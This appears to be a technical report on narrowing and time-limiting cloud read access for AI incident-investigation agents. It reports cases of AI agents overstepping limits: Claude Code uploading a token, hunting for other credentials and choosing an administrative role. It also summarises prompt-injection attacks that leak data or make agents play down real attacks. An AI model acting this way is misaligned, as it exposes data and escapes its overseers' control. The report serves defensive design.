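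*Log-To-Leak* (2026) describes attacks that make agents leak data through a logging tool. The tests paired four models with five servers that offer tools through MCP. In the 18 pairs where the model could call the tools properly, the attack succeeded in 62.64 to 100 per cent of attempts. The lowest rate was for GPT-4o with GitHub's tools, where two earlier injection methods succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. The other two pairs, both with GPT-5, produced no leaks, but only because the model never made a valid call. An agent investigating an outage could leak data the same way if it had a similar tool, though the tests did not cover such investigations.

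DevOps Agent can open tickets and support cases and send updates to Slack. Any of these could leak data, depending on who can read what the agent posts. A private engineering channel exposes little to outsiders, but a ticket might be visible to the customer who reported the fault.

A company can close many of these routes without reducing what the agent can investigate. It can restrict web requests to a short list of approved addresses and keep the agent's messages in places outsiders can't open. Custom tools need a separate check, since AWS warns that malicious instructions could lead the agent to use them in ways the customer never intended.

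### Queries that slow a failing system

A permission rule usually controls what an agent can request, but not how much or how often. Every query uses computing power, which may be scarce during an incident. Even when the logs are on separate machines, the engineers working on the outage need those machines too.

Customers can give DevOps Agent permission to run Scan, which reads a whole table in Amazon's DynamoDB database service. If the application uses the same table, a large scan can leave less capacity for orders. In the checkout example, the payment service had only five database connections left, so a diagnostic command that ran inside the service and used one would have taken a fifth of them.

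A simple question can lead an agent to run a large query. In a July 2026 test, Takayama asked DevOps Agent to count events in an audit log. The agent used Athena, an AWS service that runs database-style queries on stored files. Its query, like the example in Takayama's request, had no date filter, so it counted everything in the table. The query scanned 6.25 gigabytes in roughly 68.5 seconds, during which the agent checked 24 times whether it had finished. Athena normally charges by the amount of data scanned. One query of this size costs little, but an agent that repeatedly queries years of logs this way could run up a noticeable bill.

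Outsiders can add to the load by triggering investigations. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, a burst of bad requests was enough to set off an alert, and the agent could then take up to 35 rounds of action. An attacker could repeat this cheaply while the company pays for the model and the queries. Google queries several sources in parallel for each alert, which saves time, but an outage that sets off twenty alerts could produce twenty sets of similar queries.

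None of these tests measured whether an agent's queries slowed an application down, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem is in practice. To limit the load, a database or query service can cap the running time, the data scanned and the number of simultaneous queries, and the agent can read from a copy of a busy database. The service that runs the queries should enforce these caps, because a prompt asking the agent to limit its queries may not work.

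### Read-only roles that can also write

Takayama's July query ran in full but never returned a count, because the agent wasn't allowed to save the result. A similar test in June had failed at an earlier step, because AWS's guardrail stopped the agent from looking up the tables. AWS then allowed those lookups, which let the July query run.

Letting the agent write its results would solve this, but AWS's list of optional permissions didn't include write access of that kind. A narrow version would let the agent write only to a folder reserved for query results. Takayama suggests using the agent's sandbox for queries instead.

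Azure SRE Agent has some write access even at the Reader level, which Microsoft recommends for "read-only diagnostics". That level includes the Monitoring Contributor role, which lets the agent change monitoring settings and acknowledge and close alerts. Reading doesn't require this role, but Microsoft includes it so that the agent can handle alerts without further setup.

The Monitoring Contributor role covers the whole subscription, an Azure container that can hold many resource groups, but the agent's reading roles cover only the groups the customer chose. Based on Microsoft's description, the agent could close an alert about a system whose logs it cannot read.

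Closing an alert can leave a failure unattended, even though it doesn't alter the application. If the agent wrongly decided that the checkout errors were harmless and closed the alert, the engineers might learn of the problem only when customers complained. An attacker could try to cause this with planted text. The studies above didn't test whether this would work, though Pandey and Bhujang got their model to play down real attacks.

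Customers can't remove this role by itself, and Microsoft doesn't explain whether removing a resource group affects a role that covers the subscription.

AWS's standard policy for DevOps Agent's reading role also allows some write actions. In June 2026, AWS moved these into a separate block, which makes them easier for customers to find. The block's label suggests that they concern the agent's own service.

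### What a time limit changes

A time limit is most useful for removing permissions while nobody needs them. If Azure's agent held the Monitoring Contributor role only during investigations, it could not close alerts at other times, but it could still close the wrong alert during an outage, when that mistake would probably do the most harm.

Time limits reduce the risk of disclosure but don't remove it. An agent that can read only during incidents gathers less data, so an eavesdropper using a flaw like Azure's would overhear less. A thief also can't use an expired credential to read more logs. But the agent may already have read sensitive data before its access expires, and a password from a log keeps working until somebody changes it. A time limit wouldn't have protected the Medicare portal, because the agent never had a grant that could expire.

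A time limit does less to prevent excessive load. It stops an agent from sending queries for hours, but Takayama's 68.5-second query would fit easily into a five-minute grant. Caps on the queries themselves limit load more directly.

Manipulation is the harm that a time limit reduces least. Planted text can sit in the logs until the next investigation begins, or the attacker may be able to trigger one. In tests by Pasquini and colleagues, the errors that carried the text into the telemetry also set off the alert. If a company grants access automatically whenever an alert fires, an outsider can choose when the agent gets access.

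## How can read access be limited to one investigation?

An agent with a five-minute grant can still read everything its role covers in that time. To reduce that exposure, a company has to narrow the grant's scope as well as its duration. It can limit the actions the agent may take, the resources it may read, the environment (production or testing) and the region. It can also limit the period the data covers, the fields in each result, the volume of queries and where the agent may send what it finds.

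No single system enforces all eight limits well. Cloud permissions mostly control which actions an identity may perform on a resource, and they rarely depend on the rest of the query or the answer. A log store or monitoring tool processes both the full query and the answer, so it can enforce more of the limits if its maker has built the controls. A company can also put a query proxy in front of the data. This program checks and runs each of the agent's queries, and it can edit the answer before returning it.

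| What to limit | Cloud permissions | Log store or monitoring tool | Query proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Yes | Usually, through its own roles | Yes |
| Resource | Yes, for actions that accept a resource limit | Often, by dataset or project | Yes |
| Environment | Yes, most reliably with separate accounts | If the data carries environment labels | Yes |
| Region | Yes | If it stores each region's data separately | Yes |
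| Period of the data | Rarely | By deleting old data, or with a cap if the tool has one | Yes |
| Fields returned | Rarely | Often, by masking | Yes |
| Query volume | Rarely | Often, with caps on time, size or rate | Yes |
| Where results may go | Only for destinations in the same cloud | Only for its own exports | Only if the agent's outgoing messages pass through it |

The proxy is useful only if the agent can't bypass it, so the proxy should hold the credential for the log store, and the agent's own role should have no permission to read logs. A company that uses AWS DevOps Agent could remove the log permissions from the agent's role and give the agent access to the proxy as an MCP server.

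### A scope for the checkout incident

Suppose the online shop runs its own agent, and an access broker issues the agent's credentials. At 14:02 an alert fires for the checkout service, and the topology shows that checkout depends directly on the payment and stock services. The broker can set the scope of access from the alert and the topology without using the agent's language model, so an attacker can't widen the scope by planting text in a log.

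The broker starts from a role with broad read access, such as one that uses AWS's standard policy for DevOps Agent. That policy covers more than a hundred AWS services, and for all of them except API Gateway, the listed permissions apply to every resource in the account (AWS, 2026). A role with this policy can search any log group, which is where CloudWatch, AWS's monitoring service, keeps related logs.

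When the broker requests a credential for the role, it attaches a session policy like this one:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": ["logs:FilterLogEvents", "logs:StartQuery"],
      "Resource": [
        "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/checkout:*",
        "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/payment:*",
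        "arn:aws:logs:eu-west-1:111122223333:log-group:/shop/stock:*"
      ]
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": [
        "logs:GetQueryResults",
        "cloudwatch:GetMetricData",
        "xray:GetTraceSummaries",
        "xray:BatchGetTraces"
      ],
      "Resource": "*"
    }
  ]
}
```

The first block allows searches of three log groups. Each resource name includes a region (eu-west-1 is Ireland) and an account number, so it also limits access to that region and, if production has its own account, to that environment. The second block allows access to query results, metrics and traces, and its asterisk means every resource.

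The word "Allow" is slightly misleading here, because a session policy can't grant permissions. AWS permits a request only if the role's policy and the session policy both allow it.

| Request | Role's policy | Session policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the payment service's logs | Allows it | Allows it | Permitted |
| Search the payroll system's logs | Allows it | Doesn't | Refused |
| List the company's servers | Allows it | Doesn't | Refused |
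| Read a stored password, if someone adds this to the session policy by mistake | Doesn't | Allows it | Refused |

The last row shows that a broker can safely write session policies automatically, because a mistake in one can never give the agent more access than the role had. A mistake can still leave the agent with too much of the role's access or too little.

DevOps Agent works the same way, except that AWS attaches the session policy (its guardrail) and uses it as a general limit on the agent's permissions. A customer who looks at only one of the two policies can easily misjudge what the agent can do. For example, the same guide includes a sample policy with eight actions. In May, two of them, reading log events and retrieving a program that runs on AWS's Lambda service, were in neither the standard policy nor AWS's list of optional extras, so under AWS's rule the guardrail would have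 blocked both.

AWS attaches the session policy, so a DevOps Agent customer who wants a different scope for each incident has to set it through the roles. The customer could keep several Agent Spaces with narrow roles, perhaps one for purchases and one for deliveries, and send each alert to the matching space. Changing a single role's policy at the start of each incident would be more precise, but a person or a program would have to rewrite permissions during an outage.

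### Reads that AWS can't limit to one resource

The second block of the worked policy uses an asterisk because some AWS actions can't be limited to specific resources. A policy can limit log searches to particular log groups, but it traditionally couldn't limit reads of CloudWatch metrics or of traces in X-Ray, AWS's tracing service, in the same way. An identity that can read one service's metrics can therefore read the whole account's. AWS changes these rules from time to time, so anyone writing a policy should look up each action in AWS's Service Authorization Reference, which lists the kinds of resource a policy can name for every action.

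This may not matter much for metrics, which are mostly counts and timings. An agent that can see the recommendation service's error rate learns little private information. Traces are more of a concern because they can include web addresses and customer numbers. A company that needs to keep traces separate can put sensitive services in their own AWS account or have the agent read traces through a proxy.

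The action that fetches query results takes a query identifier rather than a log group name. An agent that could also list other people's recent queries might therefore be able to fetch results from a log group it isn't allowed to search. To prevent this, the worked policy leaves out the listing action, although AWS's standard policy includes it.

A limit that AWS doesn't support can also break an investigation. To show how to restrict access by tag (a label that customers attach to resources), AWS suggests a policy that lets the agent describe only virtual servers tagged as production. But AWS says elsewhere in the same user guide that these Describe calls don't support permissions for individual resources. If that is right, the condition can never be met, and an agent given this policy probably couldn't list any servers. Testing the policy before an incident would be wise.

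Limits by name and region are more dependable where the action supports them. In other examples, AWS restricts the agent to Lambda functions whose names begin with "production-", or to two American regions. The name limit works only if the company names its functions consistently. An engineer who calls a new function "prod-payments" would unintentionally hide it from the agent.

### The same limits in Kubernetes

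If the shop runs its services on Kubernetes, the connection limit that caused the outage may be stored inside the cluster, where the AWS session policy above doesn't reach. Kubernetes has its own roles. Companies often divide a cluster into namespaces, which are named compartments for related resources, and an ordinary Kubernetes role applies to only one of them. If the payment service has its own namespace, this role would let the agent investigate it:

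```yaml
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: incident-reader
  namespace: payment
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log", "configmaps", "events"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments", "replicasets"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
```

A pod is a running instance of a service, and "pods/log" covers its log output. Configuration maps hold ordinary settings, and deployments and replica sets describe how Kubernetes runs the current and recent versions of the service. By reading these, the agent could find the limit of five connections and the release at 13:57. An administrator or the access broker assigns the role to the agent with a separate record called a role binding, and does the same in the checkout and stock namespaces.

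The role gives no access to secrets, the records where Kubernetes keeps passwords and keys, because its rules don't include them. It also omits permission to run commands inside a pod, because a role can't allow harmless commands while blocking those that change something.

Kubernetes roles only add permissions, so the agent can do whatever any of its roles allows. If it already has a role for reading the whole cluster, adding a narrow role doesn't reduce its access. Kubernetes roles have no equivalent of an AWS session policy, which limits a session to the permissions that both the policy and the role allow. The agent should therefore have no standing role in the cluster and receive the narrow one when the incident starts.

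With this role, the agent can still read passwords that programmers sometimes put in a pod's environment variables or in a configuration map. The role also can't limit the agent to one service when several share a namespace. Kubernetes lets a role name individual pods, but pod names usually change with each release, so a list written in advance would soon be out of date.

### Months of logs in a one-hour grant

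A credential's expiry limits when the agent can make a request, but not how old the returned data can be. CloudWatch keeps logs indefinitely unless the customer sets a retention period. An agent whose credential is valid from 14:02 to 15:02 could therefore read every checkout log since the shop opened. The example session policy doesn't prevent this, because AWS permissions can't restrict the dates in a log search.

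A proxy can apply such a rule. Suppose the grant covers logs from 13:00 onwards. When the agent sends a search, the proxy compares the search's log group, start time and end time with the grant. If they fit, the proxy runs the search with its own credential, removes or masks sensitive fields, cuts the result to a maximum size and returns it.

If the requested time range doesn't fit within the allowed one, the proxy can refuse the search or shorten it. Shortening lets the investigation continue, but the proxy has to tell the agent what it did. If a fault began at 11:30, an agent that asked for logs from 08:00 but received only those from 13:00 would find errors in the first line. Without a warning, it might report that the fault began at 13:00 and blame whatever changed then.

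How far back the agent should be able to read depends on the type of data. To judge whether 14:00 is unusually busy, it needs metrics from the same hour last week. Some faults also take weeks to appear, as when a program slowly uses up its memory after a release. A reasonable starting point would be an hour or two of logs but a month of metrics and deployment history, since older logs are the most likely to expose people unconnected to the incident.

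Masking hides part of a result and leaves the rest readable. A customer can set a CloudWatch data protection policy that masks patterns such as card numbers for anyone without a special permission to unmask them. AWS's standard policy for DevOps Agent didn't include that permission in May, so the masks would have applied to the agent. However, CloudWatch masks only logs that arrive after the customer turns masking on, and data that fits none of the patterns stays readable.

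A good mask preserves the patterns an investigator needs. If the proxy replaces every customer number with the same row of asterisks, the agent can't tell whether fifty failed orders came from fifty customers or from one customer trying repeatedly. Pasquini and colleagues' AIOpsShield avoids this by using consistent labels, which would also work for customer numbers.

Cloud permissions can sometimes limit access to stored data without a proxy. A DynamoDB policy, for example, can list the fields an identity may read, so an agent could see an order's status and time but not its delivery address.

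### AWS's reading policy keeps growing

Customers who don't want to write a policy can attach AWS's standard one, *AIDevOpsAgentAccessPolicy*. AWS attaches it automatically for customers who activate the agent through its support site. But AWS can change the policy at any time, and has done so often.

Takayama lists nine versions between 26 March and 2 July 2026. One of them changed nothing. Most of the others added permissions:

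| Version | Date in 2026 | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 March | First version |
| 2 | 23 April | Wider access to database performance data; list of service quotas |
| 3 | 7 May | Wider access to cost data |
| 4 | 11 May | None |
| 5 | 1 June | Findings from Security Hub, which collects security warnings |
| 6 | 6 June | More of DevOps Agent's own stored material; resilience assessments |
| 7 | 24 June | Separate block for write actions; direct reading of log events; more security findings; results of commands run on servers |
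| 8 | 26 June | Billing exports; 14 more actions for the data catalogue Glue |
| 9 | 2 July | Nine actions for network connections; more Glue actions |

Version 9 was still current on 31 July. On 28 August, Takayama added that every permission update before that month's directed actions had extended what the agent could read. AWS's change log for the user guide lists documentation changes up to 11 November but has no entries for new versions of this policy. A customer can find the current version number with a single AWS command that lists a policy's versions.

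New versions of the policy very likely reach existing customers without any action from them. AWS explains, on the reference page for a different managed policy, *AmazonQDeveloperAccess*, that it checks each request against the policy's default version. When AWS makes a new version the default, that version should apply to every role that already has the policy attached.

A customer might therefore have read version 1 carefully in March, then approved and attached it. By July, the same agent could read lists of the company's known security weaknesses and the output of commands that administrators had run on its servers. Each addition could help an investigation, but a list of unfixed weaknesses would also help an attacker, and nobody at the company had decided that the agent should see it.

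AWS has also moved permissions from optional to standard. In May, the optional list covered only stored files and Direct Connect, which links a company's own network to AWS. The list has grown since then, but version 9 moved Direct Connect into the standard policy, which gave that access even to customers who had declined it.

Another optional permission, *ssm:GetParameter*, makes less difference than it seems to. In July, AWS listed it as an extra that customers could add to let the agent read application settings. But the May policy already included *ssm:GetParameters*, which reads several named settings at once, and Takayama's list shows no sign that AWS has removed it. A customer who declined the extra may well have assumed the agent couldn't read those settings. The policy does exclude some sensitive data. In May, for example, the agent could list the entries in AWS's password store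 but not open them.

Customers who object to the growth can attach their own copy of the policy. AWS won't change the copy, so they have to maintain it themselves. A copy made in early June would have lacked the Glue permissions that later let Takayama's audit-log query run. Or they can keep AWS's policy and add a rule that denies access to named resources, such as the payroll log groups. In AWS, a denial overrides any permission, so a later version of the standard policy couldn't restore access to them. This seems the better choice for most companies because it protects the data they worry about most and still gives the agent the permissions AWS adds, although it doesn't protect anything the company forgot to name.

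### When the scope is too narrow

AWS warns that an agent restricted too tightly may not find causes in supporting infrastructure outside its scope, such as networks, databases, storage, servers, monitoring services and the permission system itself. It recommends that customers include whatever the application depends on.

The example scope for the checkout incident includes the right services, but partly by luck. Suppose the payment service had kept its fifty connections, and the recommendation service had overloaded the database they share. The payment log would contain much the same message, and the metrics would show a busy database. But the recommendation service isn't one of checkout's dependencies, so its logs and configuration would be outside the scope. The agent could establish that the database was overloaded without finding out which service was responsible.

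An agent in that position may not report that it is stuck. In Clark and colleagues' tests, agents tended to settle on the first plausible anomaly, and a narrow scope leaves fewer anomalies to choose from. The agent might recommend a larger database, which would cost money without fixing the fault.

The topology can help an agent recognise what it can't read. According to AWS, the map that DevOps Agent uses can show resources whose details the agent's role can't open. AWS treats this as a problem for the customer to fix, and warns that the map is not a guide to the agent's actual permissions. However, if an agent sees that a recommendation service is connected to the overloaded database but is denied access to its details, it can list that service in its report as something it couldn't check. An engineer can then look, or the agent can ask for wider access.

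Running the same agent on the same failures with wide permissions and then with narrow ones would directly test how much accuracy it loses when its scope shrinks. The evidence so far is less direct. Clark and colleagues' agents almost never looked at the deployment configuration, even in problems where they needed it, so removing that permission would have changed few of their answers. A narrow scope does the most harm to an agent that would have used the missing data well, so narrowing may reduce accuracy more as agents improve.

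By contrast, AIOpsShield hid a good deal of text with little downside. Together, these results suggest narrowing the content and period of the logs before the list of services. For the checkout incident, the agent could have the metrics, topology and deployment history of the whole shop, but only recent, masked logs from three services. It would see that the recommendation service had become much busier, without reading anything a customer had typed there.

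### Deriving permissions from the task

The scope in the worked example follows a fixed rule that includes the service named in the alert and its direct dependencies. Some researchers want software to work out the permissions from the task and adjust them as the task proceeds. This might avoid the mistake with the recommendation service, but only if the method works for a task whose answer nobody knows yet.

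*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) proposes showing an agent only the tools it needs at each step. Someone first lists the information each tool requires and produces, its risk, and any authorisation it needs. Software then looks for the best chain of tools to get the agent from what it knows to its goal, and shows it the next tools in that chain. A tool that changes something stays hidden until a trusted source, such as the user, authorises it.

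In tests on the researchers' own set of tasks, this protection kept unauthorised high-risk tools out of the agent's reach, so planted instructions couldn't trigger them. Agents still completed the tasks that needed high-risk tools. Seven commercially hosted models showed the same pattern. The protection failed when planted text could forge the authorisation.

The method does much less for an agent that only reads, because its scoring doesn't account for what a tool reads. It picks the chain with the lowest total score. Each tool adds 1 point plus a penalty, which is the tool's risk multiplied by a setting that defaults to 2. Irreversible actions have a risk of 4, so each adds 9 points. Reading tools have a risk of zero, so each adds 1 point. If the agent could find a cause with either three narrow log searches or two steps that include reading the whole customer database, the method would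 choose the two steps, because they score 2 and the searches score 3.

It also requires knowing in advance which tool will produce the answer. That is straightforward when an agent has to send an email, but when it has to find out why checkout is failing, the answer could come from almost any of the company's tools for reading data. Also, one log-search tool may cover every log group, so revealing the tool doesn't limit which logs the agent may search.

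Iyer and Babu provide measures of the share of steps at which the agent could see the tool it needed next, and the share of tasks that failed because a necessary tool never appeared. A test of investigation agents could apply these measures to log groups instead of tools, which would show how often a narrow scope hides the cause of an incident.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026), the agent starts with a small baseline of access and can request more, up to a limit set by its owner. Each extension has a price, deducted from a budget that refills over time. The agent can see the prices, so it can choose a route that uses less of its budget or give back access it no longer needs. Extra access also expires after a set time.

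Agents seem to need such an incentive. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 11 AI agents in 544 scenarios where a tool with fewer privileges would have been enough. Six of the agents chose a more privileged tool more than 30 per cent of the time.

The price of a permission depends partly on how much power it gives. In the researchers' illustration, permission to read a resource has a weight of 1, to write to it 3, and to administer it 9. The price also depends on how close the agent is to a dangerous combination: untrusted text, sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change something. The agent may never have all three in one session. If it has a share *φ* of them, the price is multiplied by 1/(1 − *φ*), which is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two.

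This scheme would offer little guidance in the checkout incident. Checkout logs contain untrusted text typed by customers and sensitive delivery addresses. An agent whose baseline includes those logs starts with two of the three properties, so its multiplier is 3 before it asks for anything. Each further log group has a weight of 1, so the payment logs, which the agent needs, would use as much of the budget as an unrelated service's logs that also hold customer data. Repeated requests also use increasing amounts of the budget, and when it runs out, the agent falls back to its baseline and has to ask its owner. The hardest incidents, which need the most reading, would use up the budget fastest.

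The ban on the third property is more useful. It would stop the agent from opening a support ticket that outsiders can read, even after the agent has given back its access to the logs. Parkinson and colleagues count everything the agent has had access to since the session began, because what it has read stays in its working memory. The ban limits where results may go, which AWS permissions and a query proxy can only partly do. The researchers present the whole scheme as a proposal and leave open how well it would work in practice.

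Neither method addresses what many small reads reveal together. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and argues that a system should decide whether to allow each tool call separately, based on who delegated the task, the operation, the target, the exact arguments, the scope, the time, and where the text that prompted the call came from. A query proxy can check most of these, but the review identifies bounds on aggregation as one of the main problems that existing mechanisms don't solve.

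Even if the proxy returns at most 200 log lines per search, an agent that makes 25 searches may read 5,000 lines about thousands of customers. The proxy could keep a running total of the different customers whose records it has returned and stop at, say, 500. The agent might then be unable to find a fault that affects one customer in a thousand, because it would have to look at many healthy orders to find the few that failed.

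## How is temporary access granted, and who approves it?

When the checkout alert fires at 14:02, the shop's investigation agent can't read anything. A minute later, it should be able to read the shop's metrics, its topology, and recent logs from three services. First, the access broker must establish which agent is asking and whether there is an incident. Someone must also approve the access, either on the spot or by writing a rule beforehand.

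### The grant, step by step

The alert first opens an incident record, INC-4127. The monitoring system fills in the affected service (checkout), the time and the alert that fired. A rule then maps the service to a scope, as the previous section described. The shop's security and on-call teams agreed on this rule weeks earlier, so they have in effect already approved the grant.

The agent asks the broker for access and gives the incident number, INC-4127. The broker confirms the agent's identity from a signed statement by the platform the agent runs on. It then checks in the incident system that the incident is open and assigned to this agent. The broker shouldn't rely on the agent's own account of the incident.

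An agent needs a credential to ask the broker for a credential, so Surapani and colleagues recommend separating the agent's identity from its authority to read data. The agent has a permanent platform identity, which only lets it contact the broker. It receives the authority to read data only after the broker has checked its request.

If the checks pass, the broker issues a credential that lasts 15 minutes and labels it with the incident number. On AWS, the label can go in the session name, which appears in the audit log with each request AWS records. An engineer who later notices an unexpected search of the payment logs can trace it to INC-4127.

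The grant runs until 15:02, so the broker has to renew the credential several times. Before each renewal, it checks whether the incident is still open. If an engineer has closed it, the broker issues no new credential and the last one soon expires. At 15:02 the broker stops renewing unless a person extends the grant, because access could otherwise continue indefinitely if someone forgot to close the incident.

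Some companies already grant engineers access in a similar way. *How incident.io and Apono Enable Just-in-Time Access for Incident Response* (Boggess, 2026) describes a product that connects Apono's broker to an on-call scheduling service. Engineers receive certain privileges when their shift starts and lose them when it ends. During an incident, the broker can approve further requests automatically, set an expiry and log each grant against the incident. An agent is always on call, so shift-based privileges would give it standing access, and its access has to depend on an incident instead.

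### Keeping the credential away from the model

The broker should give the credential to the query proxy or to the software that runs the agent's tools, never to the language model. Anything in a model's context, the text it is working from, can end up in a report or a support ticket. Agents also misuse credentials without an attacker's help. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, describes one incident in which the company's coding agent, Claude Code, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster. In another, the agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and began looking through configuration files and environment variables (settings a program receives when it starts) for other tokens to use.

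An investigation agent with a narrow scope will meet many permission errors, so any other credentials it could try should be out of its reach too. MCP servers that run on the same machine as the agent need care because, under the protocol's rules, they should take their credentials from the environment. If the agent can also run commands there, it may be able to read those credentials.

Hiding the credential prevents the agent from taking it elsewhere or passing it on. The agent can still misuse the tools it has, because it can send any query that the proxy accepts.

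### Recording both the agent and the person

At 14:05 the on-call engineer, Maria, joins the incident and tells the agent to continue on her behalf. The agent's requests to the log store should now identify both Maria and the agent. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693) defines a way for software to exchange one token for another suited to a particular use. It distinguishes impersonation, in which the new token identifies only the person, from delegation, in which it identifies both the person and whoever is acting for them.

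For delegation, the broker needs a subject token that represents Maria and an actor token that represents the agent. The actor token is optional in the standard, but without it the result can only be impersonation. Maria's token may also contain a field called "may_act", which names the agent as entitled to act for her. The broker checks both tokens and issues a new one with contents like these:

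```json
{
  "iss": "https://broker.shop.example",
  "aud": "https://logs.shop.example",
  "sub": "maria@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "investigation-agent" },
  "exp": 1794406800,
  "incident": "INC-4127",
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "incident_log_search",
      "actions": ["search"],
      "services": ["checkout", "payment", "stock"],
      "logs_from": "13:00"
    }
  ]
}
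```

The token identifies its issuer (iss), the system that should accept it (aud), the person (sub) and the agent acting for her (act). Its expiry time (exp) is 14:20, written as seconds since 1970. The incident field is the shop's own addition.

The last field comes from another OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396). OAuth normally describes a scope with short labels such as "files.read". Surapani and colleagues point out that these labels can't express which documents a task needs, how many requests it may make, or that access should end with the task. Rich Authorization Requests add a list of structured entries, each with a type. Whoever defines the type decides what else the entry contains, so the shop can include the services and the earliest log time. The log store or proxy has to parse and enforce these entries, because if it checked only the expiry time, the agent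 could search everything.

Jones and colleagues let each company decide what the new token should allow. The safest choice is to allow only what both the incident rule and Maria's own permissions cover. Otherwise, she could use the agent to read logs she isn't allowed to open herself.

Between 14:02 and 14:05, the token should name only the agent, because Maria was on the schedule but hadn't authorised anything. A record that named her would mislead anyone who checked it later.

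Token exchange also lets the broker check that the incident is still open before renewing the agent's access. Renewing Maria's login doesn't extend the agent's token, and a server that exchanges one temporary credential for another typically doesn't issue a refresh token. The broker therefore has to carry out a new exchange for each renewal.

### Where the standards stand

The rules for using RFC 8693 and RFC 9396 with AI agents are unfinished, though both RFCs are complete. The July version of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional. It requires web-based servers that support authorisation to reject any token meant for another server, so an agent couldn't use its log-search token to open a database. It doesn't list either RFC among the standards it builds on.

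The Model Context Protocol's main way of granting access opens a browser window in which a person approves the request. This doesn't work when an agent needs access before anyone has joined the incident. The protocol's roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026), last updated on 16 November, acknowledges that authorisation "assumes a person with a browser at consent time" and that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens. The maintainers plan to work on agent identity and token exchange, but the working group was still forming when the roadmap was updated. They have also moved the protocol's next release from December 2026 to 30 March 2027, and don't promise that it will include this work.

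Companies can already avoid the browser prompts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog describes a stable extension that lets an organisation grant access to MCP servers centrally. However, the extension connects users from their first login, so by itself it is closer to standing access than to a grant for one incident.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, has several drafts about agents. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how existing standards could apply to agents and where there are gaps. An IETF working group adopted the draft and had replaced it with its own version by September. The group is still developing the text, and the IETF may change it a great deal before approving it.

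Most of the other drafts are proposals by individuals, which lapse after about six months unless someone renews them. *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposed a way for agents to act on behalf of users, but it expired in February 2026. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) argues that the existing specifications still don't give a consistent way to represent who is acting for whom. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Xue, 2026) tries to combine several OAuth extensions, including ones for evidence of consent. Until the IETF settles on a standard, a company has to work out many of these details itself, and two vendors' products may well interpret the same token differently.

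### A rule, the on-call engineer or a second person

An automated rule can approve access at any hour, even when nobody is available, and it applies the same conditions every time. But it can check only for what the people who wrote it anticipated. This limitation seems acceptable when the scope of access is modest and people have reviewed it in advance.

The on-call engineer knows more about the incident and can spot an unrelated request. But people who see many permission prompts tend to stop reading them. In its March post, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users accept 93 per cent of prompts. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which Anthropic published in August, gives a figure of 97 per cent.

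Most of those requests were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless. The August post also describes a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts.

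The testers were working in a test environment, so they had less reason to be careful than an engineer with access to customers' data. But an engineer in the middle of an outage is under more pressure and may not read any more carefully than the testers did. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting auto mode, which replaces most prompts with a classifier (an AI model that labels each action as safe or dangerous). Auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

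Auto mode's score is little evidence of whether software could approve an agent's reads because, according to the March post, file reads bypass the classifier. The classifier also missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified it as something the user had agreed to.

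The experiment suggests that asking an engineer to approve every query would be a mistake. At the rate that Clark and colleagues' agents sent read commands, an engineer could get more than 50 prompts within two or three investigations. People may pay more attention to larger and rarer decisions. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude shows them, compared with 3 per cent of individual requests. Some probably reject plans because they prefer another approach, but they do seem to read them. It is therefore better to ask the engineer once to approve a whole extension of the scope.

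A second approver adds little if they review the same prompt in the same way as the first. Auto mode let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped only six of those. A second approver is more useful if they know something the first doesn't, as a database's owner would. Requiring a second approver also prevents an engineer from starting an investigation, having the agent request customers' records, and then approving the request alone.

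For the shop, a sensible division might be:

| What the agent wants to read | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Metrics, topology, deployment history and recent masked logs from three services | A rule |
| Another service's logs or configuration | The on-call engineer |
| Customers' records in a database | The on-call engineer and the owner of the data |

### When the evidence points outside the scope

Suppose this time the metrics show a payments database under heavy load. At 14:07 the agent needs to find out which queries are causing the load, but the database is outside its scope.

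If the agent reaches the database through an MCP server, the server should answer with an "insufficient scope" error that lists the missing permissions. Software acting for a user should then ask for a new token that combines those permissions with its earlier ones. This tells the broker what the agent wants to read but not why, so an approver needs a fuller request:

| Part of the request | Content | Who supplies it |
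|---|---|---|
| Incident | INC-4127, open since 14:02 | Broker |
| Resource | The payments database in production | Agent |
| Action | List the queries now running, with customers' details removed | Agent |
| Evidence | Database load since 13:58; traces of failed payments | Agent names the searches, broker repeats them |
| Purpose | Find out which service is sending the slow queries | Agent |
| Why current access isn't enough | The metrics show the total load but not which service causes it | Agent |
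| End | Five minutes after approval, or when the incident closes | Broker |

The agent names the resource and the action it needs, and the broker chooses the role. In an internal incident at Anthropic, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, but auto mode blocked the attempt. An agent that could choose its own role might make the same mistake during an outage, and a tired engineer might approve it.

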